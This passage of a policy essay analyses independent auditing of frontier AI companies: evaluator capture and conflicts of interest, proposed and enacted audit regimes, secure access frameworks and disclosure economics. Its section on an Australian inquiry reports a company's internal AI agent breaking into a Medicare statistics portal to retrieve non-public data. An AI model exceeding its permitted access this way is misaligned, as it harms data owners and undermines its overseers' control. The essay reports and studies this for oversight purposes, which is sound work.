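- **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems and data as senior employees who do similar work, and can talk to staff alone.

The letter lets companies keep choosing their evaluators, a power that the Gujarat experiment took away. It also lets them pay evaluators directly. An evaluator could meet all five conditions and still know that the company will choose somebody else next year.

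Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted some of this. Anthropic agrees that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate, and the terms it gave METR in October come close to those in the letter. But it had already chosen Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. That seems to break the letter's rule on other significant business. When NPR asked about the conflict, Anthropic didn't respond and Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't mention it. The head of Faculty, the Accenture business that will do the evaluation, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

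OpenAI's main reply is that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time, and that they may ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. If such an employee approaches Apollo Research first, though, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

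The letter's protection against retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that fear spreads, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever caused the dismissals.

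### Dependence without a fee

Evaluators are much smaller than the companies they examine. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. It announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. NPR quotes one estimate that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

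METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that working with unreleased models and using companies' products without paying for all the computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Suppose an evaluator that charges no fee receives $3 million of free computing a year and expects this to continue for five years. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing all of it by 20 percentage points, publishing the report would cost the evaluator $3 million on average.

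Donors could make up for lost computing, but they cannot supply an unreleased model or its training records. METR's new money therefore makes it less dependent on companies for funds, but not for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Companies also control the timetable. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days before its release and narrowed the assessment to fit. It got four, although the evaluators' own standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. If SecureBio had refused those terms, OpenAI could have released the model without its assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

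Gyges (2026) goes further, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A month later, Anthropic gave up the power to block METR's reports, but METR can still work there only as long as Anthropic agrees.

### Ties between evaluators and AI companies

Critics object to the evaluators' personal ties as much as to their funding. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces links between AI companies, the Forum's members and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on AI safety. Some billionaires both invest in AI companies and fund the charities, which fund evaluators. Staff also move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors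 had paid for the groups that inspected those companies.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted. One item on its checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation works for the company "simultaneously", which leaves out people who left last month or hope to join next month. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and METR could still answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

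AEF-1 also doesn't forbid a company from controlling a competitor's evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't rule out the work. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Some ties are closer still. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended and that it takes no funding from frontier companies. It has also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills an evaluation needs against possible bias.

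The evaluators' broader defence is that few people understand frontier models, and most of those who do have worked with one another. Robin Bloomfield, who has assessed both nuclear safety and AI, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people under review. This is a fair reason not to ban everyone with a past connection, but a weak one for leaving recent jobs and job talks off a checklist, since adding a question takes almost no effort. METR did disclose the job talks in its report, so stricter disclosure is practical.

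Critics of the industry ties worry that an evaluator who wants a job at Anthropic might play down a danger, while critics of the movement worry that one who believes AI threatens humanity might exaggerate it. Outsiders can't assume that these biases cancel out, because nobody knows how large either is. The letter's demand for several evaluators would help only if they came from different backgrounds, since a panel funded by the same few donors could have the same blind spots.

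### Who profits from compulsory audits

Commercial assurance firms have a plainer interest, because they will have more customers if audits become compulsory. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House Accord leaves a gap by not defining who counts as an independent auditor. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and quality reviews of the auditors themselves. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance.

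Stigler argued that professions often seek licensing rules because these keep out competitors, and a rule requiring accreditation would favour firms that already have it. Desai answers that standards protect customers from worthless reports, and she also asks that they remain affordable for smaller developers. Both effects can be real. One way to separate them would be to see whether the rules test an auditor's ability to find faults, for example by planting some in a practice system, or mainly require credentials that established firms already hold.

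Nonprofits can also gain from mandates, at least in influence. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, endorsed the Illinois bill that will make audits compulsory for the largest developers from 2028. Some critics have interests of their own, too. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to check its account of OpenAI's contracts. Apollo's own description of its terms matches that account on the main points.

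### Telling a captured audit from a cooperative one

Friendly relations don't prove capture, because any auditor has to ask employees for help. The company's response to a finding it would rather not publish matters more.

One sign of a cooperative audit is that the auditor can follow unexpected leads. To its credit, OpenAI let the Hugging Face investigators come back twice after they noticed missing transcripts. Redactions are also informative, provided someone outside the company can read what it removed. If two findings would help competitors equally and the company redacts only the embarrassing one, keeping information from competitors isn't the real reason. A reviewer sworn to confidentiality could make that comparison across a whole report.

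A series of reports can reveal signs of manipulation that a single report can't. In Gujarat, the suspicious sign was the number of readings just below the limit. If AI auditors repeatedly placed models just short of the threshold that would trigger expensive safeguards, readers would have reason to suspect that someone had chosen the result first and fitted the findings to it.

A single clean report is also weak evidence that an auditor has been captured. Suppose an honest auditor would report a serious fault in 40% of audits and a captured one in only 5%. One clean report would raise the odds of capture by a factor of about 1.6, and five in a row would raise them about tenfold, unless the companies had become safer. One serious published fault would cut the odds to an eighth of what they were. By that standard, METR's November reports on Anthropic are encouraging, although a clever company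 might tolerate mild criticism to make later praise believable.

How a company treats its evaluators after an unfavourable report is a harder test. The company is probably cooperating in good faith if those who criticise it keep their access at the same rate as those who praise it. But if it quietly lets the critics' agreements lapse, the remaining evaluators will understand why and soften their reports without being asked.

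## What the proposed audit regimes would require

A company can quietly drop a critical evaluator because it was never required to invite that evaluator. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several rules that would limit this freedom. The table compares them by what a company would have to give up. It leaves out New York and California, whose laws don't yet require frontier companies to hire an auditor.

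| Regime | Who chooses and pays | Access | Publication | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | Company, on standard terms | Deeper at each level | Redacted public report, full report for the board | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Company arranges a yearly audit | Set by law | Set by law | Legal duty from 2028 |
| European AI Act | European Commission | Documents, the model, source code | No duty to publish | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
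| European code of practice | Company | Adequate for the test | Evaluators control their own findings, within confidentiality terms | None directly |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Company | Whatever is reasonably necessary | Company publishes a redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Company, from a licensed list | The same, all year round | The same, but officials can read the full report | The same |
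| White House Accord | Company | Undefined | Undefined | None |

As of early December 2026, the European AI Act is the only law in the table whose powers are in force. It already lets the Commission order an examination of a particular model, but none of the laws discussed here yet requires regular external audits of frontier companies.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is of little use to readers who don't know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which run from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks on a whole company.

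At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 is the best current practice in AI, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. METR's work at Anthropic looks nearer to AAL-2, since METR studied the company's research as a whole and could compare the private risk report with the public one.

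Auditors at AAL-3 would assume still less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. To rule out deception, an auditor would need to know, for example, that the company wasn't training another model on undisclosed chips. Brundage and colleagues want governments, donors and companies to fund research on such problems, and the leading companies to try AAL-3 audits first.

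They also want findings to expire. For example, an auditor might conclude that a company's monitoring is adequate because it covers every AI agent in internal use. If the company then launches 500 agents without monitoring, the finding should lapse automatically, even if the report is only a week old. Automated checks would detect such changes, while auditors would return after serious incidents and periodically review matters that change more slowly, such as how the company makes decisions.

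This proposal deals well with secrecy, because a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. It also partly protects against capture. Companies couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving from a company to an auditor or the reverse. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit American public companies. The company would still normally pay for the audit, although Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives.

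The proposal does less to address the fear of what others will do with the findings. Its legal safe harbours protect auditors and researchers, not the company under audit. Deeper access also makes a damaging finding more likely, so a company would need more trust in any promise of leniency. A company might therefore welcome AAL-1 and refuse AAL-2 without being inconsistent.

Brundage and colleagues would use purchasing terms to apply audit requirements to government uses of AI, with especially strong requirements in defence and health. But an agency would have to want those terms, and they would bind its supplier more than the agency itself.

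### What American states have enacted

Illinois has gone furthest. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, and sets rules on access, record-keeping and publication. Developers must also publish a safety framework, update it annually, and issue a report before releasing a new or modified model.

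A mandate removes the easiest way to resist an audit, which is never to invite an auditor. It also addresses Olson's problem, because the public no longer has to campaign for each audit. But the developer still arranges the audit, and Illinois can't promise that federal prosecutors or other states will be lenient about what the auditor finds. A company that feared the findings before the law passed will still fear them, and may try to narrow the audit's scope.

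California has begun by regulating the auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would check developers. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. California laws ordinarily take effect the January after they pass, so by December 2026 neither had changed how anyone audits a frontier company. In Virginia, which is at an earlier stage, the legislature has asked a commission to recommend a licensing law.

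These measures address capture and incompetence, but companies can still refuse audits. The register also carries the risk Stigler saw in professional licensing, since high fees or a preference for accounting credentials could shut out small research groups that are good at finding faults.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not require audits, but its reporting duty may encourage them, because a company that expects a fault to come out anyway has less to lose by letting an auditor find it.

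These laws regulate developers and don't subject federal agencies to audits. A state couldn't order an audit of the Pentagon, because the Constitution bars states from regulating federal operations.

### What Europe can already demand

Under Article 91 of the European AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and other information from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union. If that information doesn't settle whether the company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code.

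These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties did. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European regime therefore takes more control away from the company than any other in the table. The company doesn't choose or pay the examiner, or decide when the examination starts, which addresses the critics' main complaint about capture. But the two articles cover documents and models, and neither gives the experts an explicit right to interview staff, so the experts could miss whatever nobody wrote down. The Commission has no duty to publish its findings. Confidentiality rules should reassure companies about their trade secrets, but they leave the public dependent on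 the Commission's judgement.

The Commission isn't offering leniency either. It can use the results to order changes, fine the company or restrict the model, so the commitment problem remains. A company that distrusts the Commission can still refuse, but refusing would be expensive.

The code of practice is more specific than the Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a reluctant company a reason to define "suitable" strictly.

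After release, signatories also promise to give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and not to sue them for good-faith testing. Evaluators control the publication of their findings, subject to any confidentiality terms they have agreed to. Those terms can be strict, as the October negotiations showed, so how much control evaluators keep depends on the contract.

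Signing is voluntary, though it gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with the Act. The Act doesn't cover purely military or national security systems. The Commission could evaluate a commercial model that an army also uses, but it couldn't examine what the army does with it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a more detailed plan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would create two kinds of audit. It defines a developer as "large" if over the previous three years it had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a "very large" developer, those figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Developers in both categories must also have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model.

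The bill would require a large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would have access to all the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, but the company could restrict note-taking and copying. The bill doesn't limit how strict these restrictions can be, so a company could try to impose terms like those in the TrueAllele case.

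A very large developer would also need a federally licensed verifier to judge whether its framework is good enough. The bill would entitle the verifier to unredacted material on request and require the company's security rules to be "narrowly tailored". The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time so that the company couldn't soften it first. The company would then publish a redacted version within 30 days and explain the redactions. If an attorney general thought a redaction too broad, a Commerce official could read the original and decide. That official would act much like the confidential reviewer who was missing when Anthropic redacted METR's report.

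The verifier would accept a model's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $50 billion and it might cause a disaster costing $2 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1%, because the expected harm is $20 billion, but fails at 3%, when the expected harm rises to $60 billion. Nobody can currently tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk with any confidence, so the result would depend heavily on who makes the estimate.

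The developer would choose its verifier. The bill has no rule against replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one, though regulations under it could add one. But a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Commerce could also order a fresh assessment to reproduce an earlier result, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. However, nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe for carelessness, only for wilful misconduct.

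Very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after Commerce first licenses one with room for a client. The duty to hire one would therefore never begin if Commerce never licensed anyone.

Another gap is in how the bill handles a bad report. The company must reply within 14 days, describing what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier must then say whether that is enough. Unless the regulations require more, a company that declined to fix the problem would apparently have met its duty by saying so. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, has asked for powers to make companies fix problems earlier.

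The fines may also be too small to deter the richest companies. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would face a maximum European fine of $600 million. At $1 million a day, a single violation would have to last 600 days to incur the same fine.

The bill offers companies no leniency in return for openness. The federal attorney general could read a verifier's full report, and participating state attorneys general would receive reports too. The bill exempts these reports from freedom of information requests but doesn't stop prosecutors from using them. Even in a compulsory audit, staff who expect their words to appear in a lawsuit will say and write less. Companies that fear arbitrary treatment would still gain something, because the bill makes the emergency procedure, with its hearings and time limits, the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model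 for posing an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill mostly does not cover government use. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and an agency's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what is lawful. A developer that supplies a model confidentially for security reasons may also delay its public safety report, as long as it sends the report to Commerce. The developer would still have to report theft of that model's weights as an incident.

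The bill would also displace state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws it would displace. Federal audits, which would start within a year of enactment, would replace Illinois's audits before those had begun.

That exchange isn't close to happening. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. OpenAI has endorsed the plan for compulsory third-party reviews, though, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

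### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The signatories agreed to four layers of control: technical safeguards and monitoring, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

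The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause about the outside assessor as calling for assessments of whether the controls are "operating as intended". That phrase matters most because the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it designed its monitoring to read one agent transcript in a thousand, and the monitoring does exactly that, an honest auditor could report no problems.

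Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor or single testing method. The document also leaves open what makes an auditor independent, how much the auditor may see, whether anyone outside the boardroom will read the report, and what happens if a company ignores it. The wording allows an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could probably satisfy it with a fairly narrow engagement. None of the four layers mentions government or military use.

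Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. On this schedule, the companies will hire the auditors before settling the standards for what the auditors are to check. This could be useful if the auditors help to write the standards, but it could also leave them waiting for their first month.

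The Accord requires so little that it threatens nobody's position and exposes hardly any secrets, which may be why six rivals signed it within weeks of the call for a slowdown. It doesn't address the commitment problem and does very little about capture. Its best feature is the board committee, because directors who have received an auditor's written warning can't easily claim later that they didn't know.

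### Matching access to the risk of a leak

Companies that refuse access usually cite security in general terms. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to make that argument more precise. Their paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, came out of three workshops with AI companies, evaluators and security specialists and reflects the views of 39 experts.

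They distinguish six types of access, from simply putting questions to a model to examining its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. They then rate how serious each of seven risks is for each type of access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from what the evaluator saw
- tampering with the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen passwords or other credentials
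- access that continues after the work has ended

The matrix lets evaluators and companies argue about one box at a time. Suppose an evaluator wants to examine a model's internals and the company objects that someone might steal the weights. The evaluator could offer to work on the company's machines, with a temporary login and no way to copy files. If the company still refuses, it has to explain which risk remains. The paper also says whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each protection, so that neither can assume the other has dealt with it.

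This directly answers the objections about security and trade secrets. But the severity ratings are the experts' judgements. Some of those experts work for companies that would prefer to share less, and Google supported the project. The access types also cover only models, data and computers, while many of the most revealing records are test logs, emails and minutes. The matrix can't help much with those records if the company mainly fears embarrassment.

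Hurel and colleagues deliberately left out regulators, law enforcement and open models. A security agency could still use a similar grid to decide what each cleared auditor sees. It would need at least one more row, for findings that are dangerous in themselves, such as which missile launchers a system fails to detect.

### Internal auditors whom outsiders can test

Another way to protect secrets is to have insiders do most of the auditing and outsiders check them. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that AI companies should adopt internal auditing, a common practice in large firms. Internal auditors are independent of the managers whose work they examine and report directly to the board. In an AI company, they could tell directors that a safety procedure wasn't working, and employees could bring them concerns in confidence.

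Schuett also listed the drawbacks of internal audit: it slows things down, senior managers can capture it, and its quality depends on the people doing it. A board that wants good news can appoint auditors who will provide it.

Outside auditors can reduce that danger by repeating some of the work, as financial auditors already do. Before relying on a client's internal auditors, financial auditors must consider whether those auditors are competent and objective, and they redo part of the internal auditors' work.

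Suppose a company's internal auditors have approved 200 safety tests, and 20 of those approvals were wrong. An outsider who repeats 20 tests chosen at random has about an 89% chance of catching at least one of the mistakes. If only four approvals were wrong, the chance falls to about 35%. Repeating a random sample is therefore a good way to expose a careless or compliant internal team, but it is much weaker against a company that hides one or two serious failures. The outsider must also choose the sample from a complete list, because the company could otherwise leave off its worst test.

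An incumbent can accept this arrangement more easily than a full external audit, because fewer outsiders see its secrets and a manager can correct an ordinary fault before it becomes public. The incumbent still faces legal risk, since a court can usually order a company to produce its internal audit files. The arrangement may also favor the incumbent too much, because the public learns whether the internal auditors are reliable but very little about what they found.

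The White House Accord already contains most of the parts of an audit regime: an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. Its signatories could make them testable by having the internal team report to the committee instead of to managers, and by letting the outside auditor repeat a random sample of the team's checks.

Security agencies could adopt the same design without giving many more people security clearances. American inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, already have other inspectors general review the quality of their audits every three years. The reviewers also work for the government, so these reviews test the auditors' competence better than their independence.

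## How states and companies differ, and what has made each accept inspection

A security agency can usually refuse an audit without consequence, but a company may have to explain its refusal to customers, investors and any government whose permission it needs. The two can therefore react very differently to an audit that would expose the same faults in each.

States can classify their records, which makes it a crime for officials to show them to outsiders. They also write the law and can exempt themselves, as European governments did when they excluded purely military systems from the AI Act. In the United States, nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, while the government can order a company to hand over documents. Taxes fund security agencies, so people who dislike how an agency uses AI can't take their money elsewhere.

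Companies have weaker versions of some of these powers. A company can call its code a trade secret, but a court can still order disclosure, as one did in New Jersey for Cybergenetics' DNA software. Customers can leave when their contracts end. An insurer can decline to cover damage an AI agent causes, and a planning authority can refuse a data centre.

A state's power over companies depends on its legislature. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models. The government's AI Security Institute is widely respected but relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

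States also have agencies that are used to being audited. Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, answers to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that auditors that year judged the agency's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective". The agency agreed to ten recommendations, according to ANAO, and had to handle a real cyber incident two years later.

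### The Australian inquiry into OpenAI

On 19 June 2026, OpenAI gave an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, the task of researching medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved some there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next through government emails and text messages. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

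OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, the company apologised for both the breach and its response to it.

A joint parliamentary committee was already studying AI, with a wide remit and a deadline of 30 November, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). On 6 October it publicly questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's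 email.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh was disappointed that the committee hadn't asked Kwon harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the committee's deputy chair later demanded to know why Walsh hadn't supplied any. But OpenAI had good reason to send a senior executive, even to a fairly gentle hearing. Both it and Anthropic wanted Australia to change its copyright law to encourage companies to train models there, and snubbing the inquiry could have weakened their case.

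The prime minister's department ran a private "rapid review" of the government's own part with several other bodies, including Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence and electronic spying. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but kept the findings secret, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

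According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Australia plans to create a regulator that can fine AI companies, and it may require them to allow independent evaluation of their models. It also plans to give government agencies clearer instructions on reporting incidents, because Services Australia took four days to investigate a breach and report it to the Signals Directorate.

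Parliament obtained some of the government's records on 23 November, when the responsible minister released almost 100 pages of messages after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The messages confirmed the nine-day delay and showed that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The government had by then been accused of vetting a letter from the AI inquiry, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

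The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's agent had broken in and the government was the victim. OpenAI also had an advantage that no state power could overcome, because it was apparently the only party that knew about the breach. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that companies could decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. But once both sides had delays to explain, OpenAI had to explain its delay to a committee, while the government could choose how much of its own review to publish.

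### Why silence costs a company more

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a seller that can prove its product's quality may have to do so even if no law requires it. Buyers know that a seller with a good product would prove it, so they take silence as a sign of poor quality.

Suppose the quality of companies' safety work is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay each company according to the quality they expect. If every company stays silent, customers assume the average, which is 50. Every company above 50 would then do better by letting an auditor prove its quality. Once they do, the silent companies all lie between 0 and 50, so customers assume 25, and every company above 25 has a reason to disclose. The average falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on until almost every company has disclosed.

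Audits cost money and may reveal secrets, so suppose that a company loses the equivalent of 10 points by disclosing. Only companies below 20 then stay silent, and customers correctly assume that a silent company is worth 10 on average. A company at 30 discloses because it gets 20 by doing so and would get only 10 by staying silent. A company at 15 would get only 5 by disclosing, so it stays silent and gets 10. A company at exactly 20 gets 10 either way.

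In this example the cut-off is always twice the cost. If disclosure cost 25, half of the companies would stay silent, and customers could infer much less from a refusal. Managed access lowers the cost of disclosure and so makes silence more suspicious, which can be useful even to people who never read the audits.

The process can also stall when outsiders can't tell whether a company has evidence to disclose, as the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free, but only half of the companies have evidence of their quality, and the rest can't prove that they have none. Customers can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or has nothing to show, so they value it at about 41, and every company with a result below that stays silent. If nine companies in ten have evidence, the cut-off falls to about 24.

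A company can benefit if customers don't know which tests it has run. It may even benefit from not running a test that might go badly. A compulsory yearly audit stops it from relying on customers' ignorance, because everybody knows that a report exists.

Australians could infer nothing from OpenAI's silence about the Medicare breach over the summer, for example, because they had no reason to think there was a breach to report. After OpenAI admitted it, they could ask other companies whether they had found similar cases. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that his company had checked "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar case in Australia, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. But Anthropic had searched its own records, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies only when outsiders can verify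 the evidence, since otherwise every company would claim to be at 100.

Real buyers may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes. In a study published in 2000, the economist Alan Mathios examined salad dressings in the United States before and after nutrition labels became compulsory. Before the change, all the low-fat dressings had labels and most of the fattier ones didn't, much as the theory predicts. But the fattiest dressings lost sales once they had to carry labels, so some shoppers hadn't guessed how fatty they were. A bank choosing an AI supplier should be more careful than someone buying salad dressing, but it may not know what to ask. Researchers could test this by checking whether companies that offer evaluators less access lose business to Anthropic as a result.

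The theory barely applies to security agencies. They have no customers who will pay less if they stay silent. They classify good results as well as bad ones, so outsiders learn nothing from any one agency's silence, and an official who published an excellent result might go to prison. A legislature could act like a suspicious customer by refusing to fund any AI system that hadn't been tested by auditors with security clearances, but its members would risk being blamed for the next attack.

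### Enron and the inspectors of auditors

Until 2002, American accounting firms largely policed themselves, reviewing one another's work under a board that their professional body funded. In 2000, when the board planned special reviews of whether firms were independent of their clients, the profession refused to pay for them.

That year Arthur Levitt chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. He tried to stop auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. Three of the five largest firms fought the plan, and members of Congress took their side. Levitt settled for weaker limits and a rule that companies must publish what they pay their auditors.

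Thanks to that rule, investors could see that the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Enron had hidden large debts in partnerships linked to it, and Andersen had approved the accounts. Enron began to admit its losses in October 2001 and was bankrupt by December. Andersen's staff had shredded documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and collapsed.

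Even after Enron, the accountants' professional body lobbied against a bill from Senator Paul Sarbanes that would create a powerful new regulator. Then, on 25 June 2002, the telecommunications company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted that it had misstated $3.8 billion of expenses. The Senate passed the bill 97–0 three weeks later, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July. The accounting firms had lost their allies, more than they had changed their minds, because millions of voters had retirement savings in shares and an election was due in November.

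The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine firms or ban them from auditing public companies. Only two of its five members may be accountants, and legally required fees fund it, so the profession can no longer cut off its funding.

The Act left audit firms with several advantages. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, although a committee of outside directors now has to make the choice. If inspectors criticise an audit firm's quality controls, the criticism stays secret as long as the firm fixes the problem within a year. The Act also gave the firms more work by requiring them to check large companies' financial controls.

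### The Church Committee and the intelligence agencies

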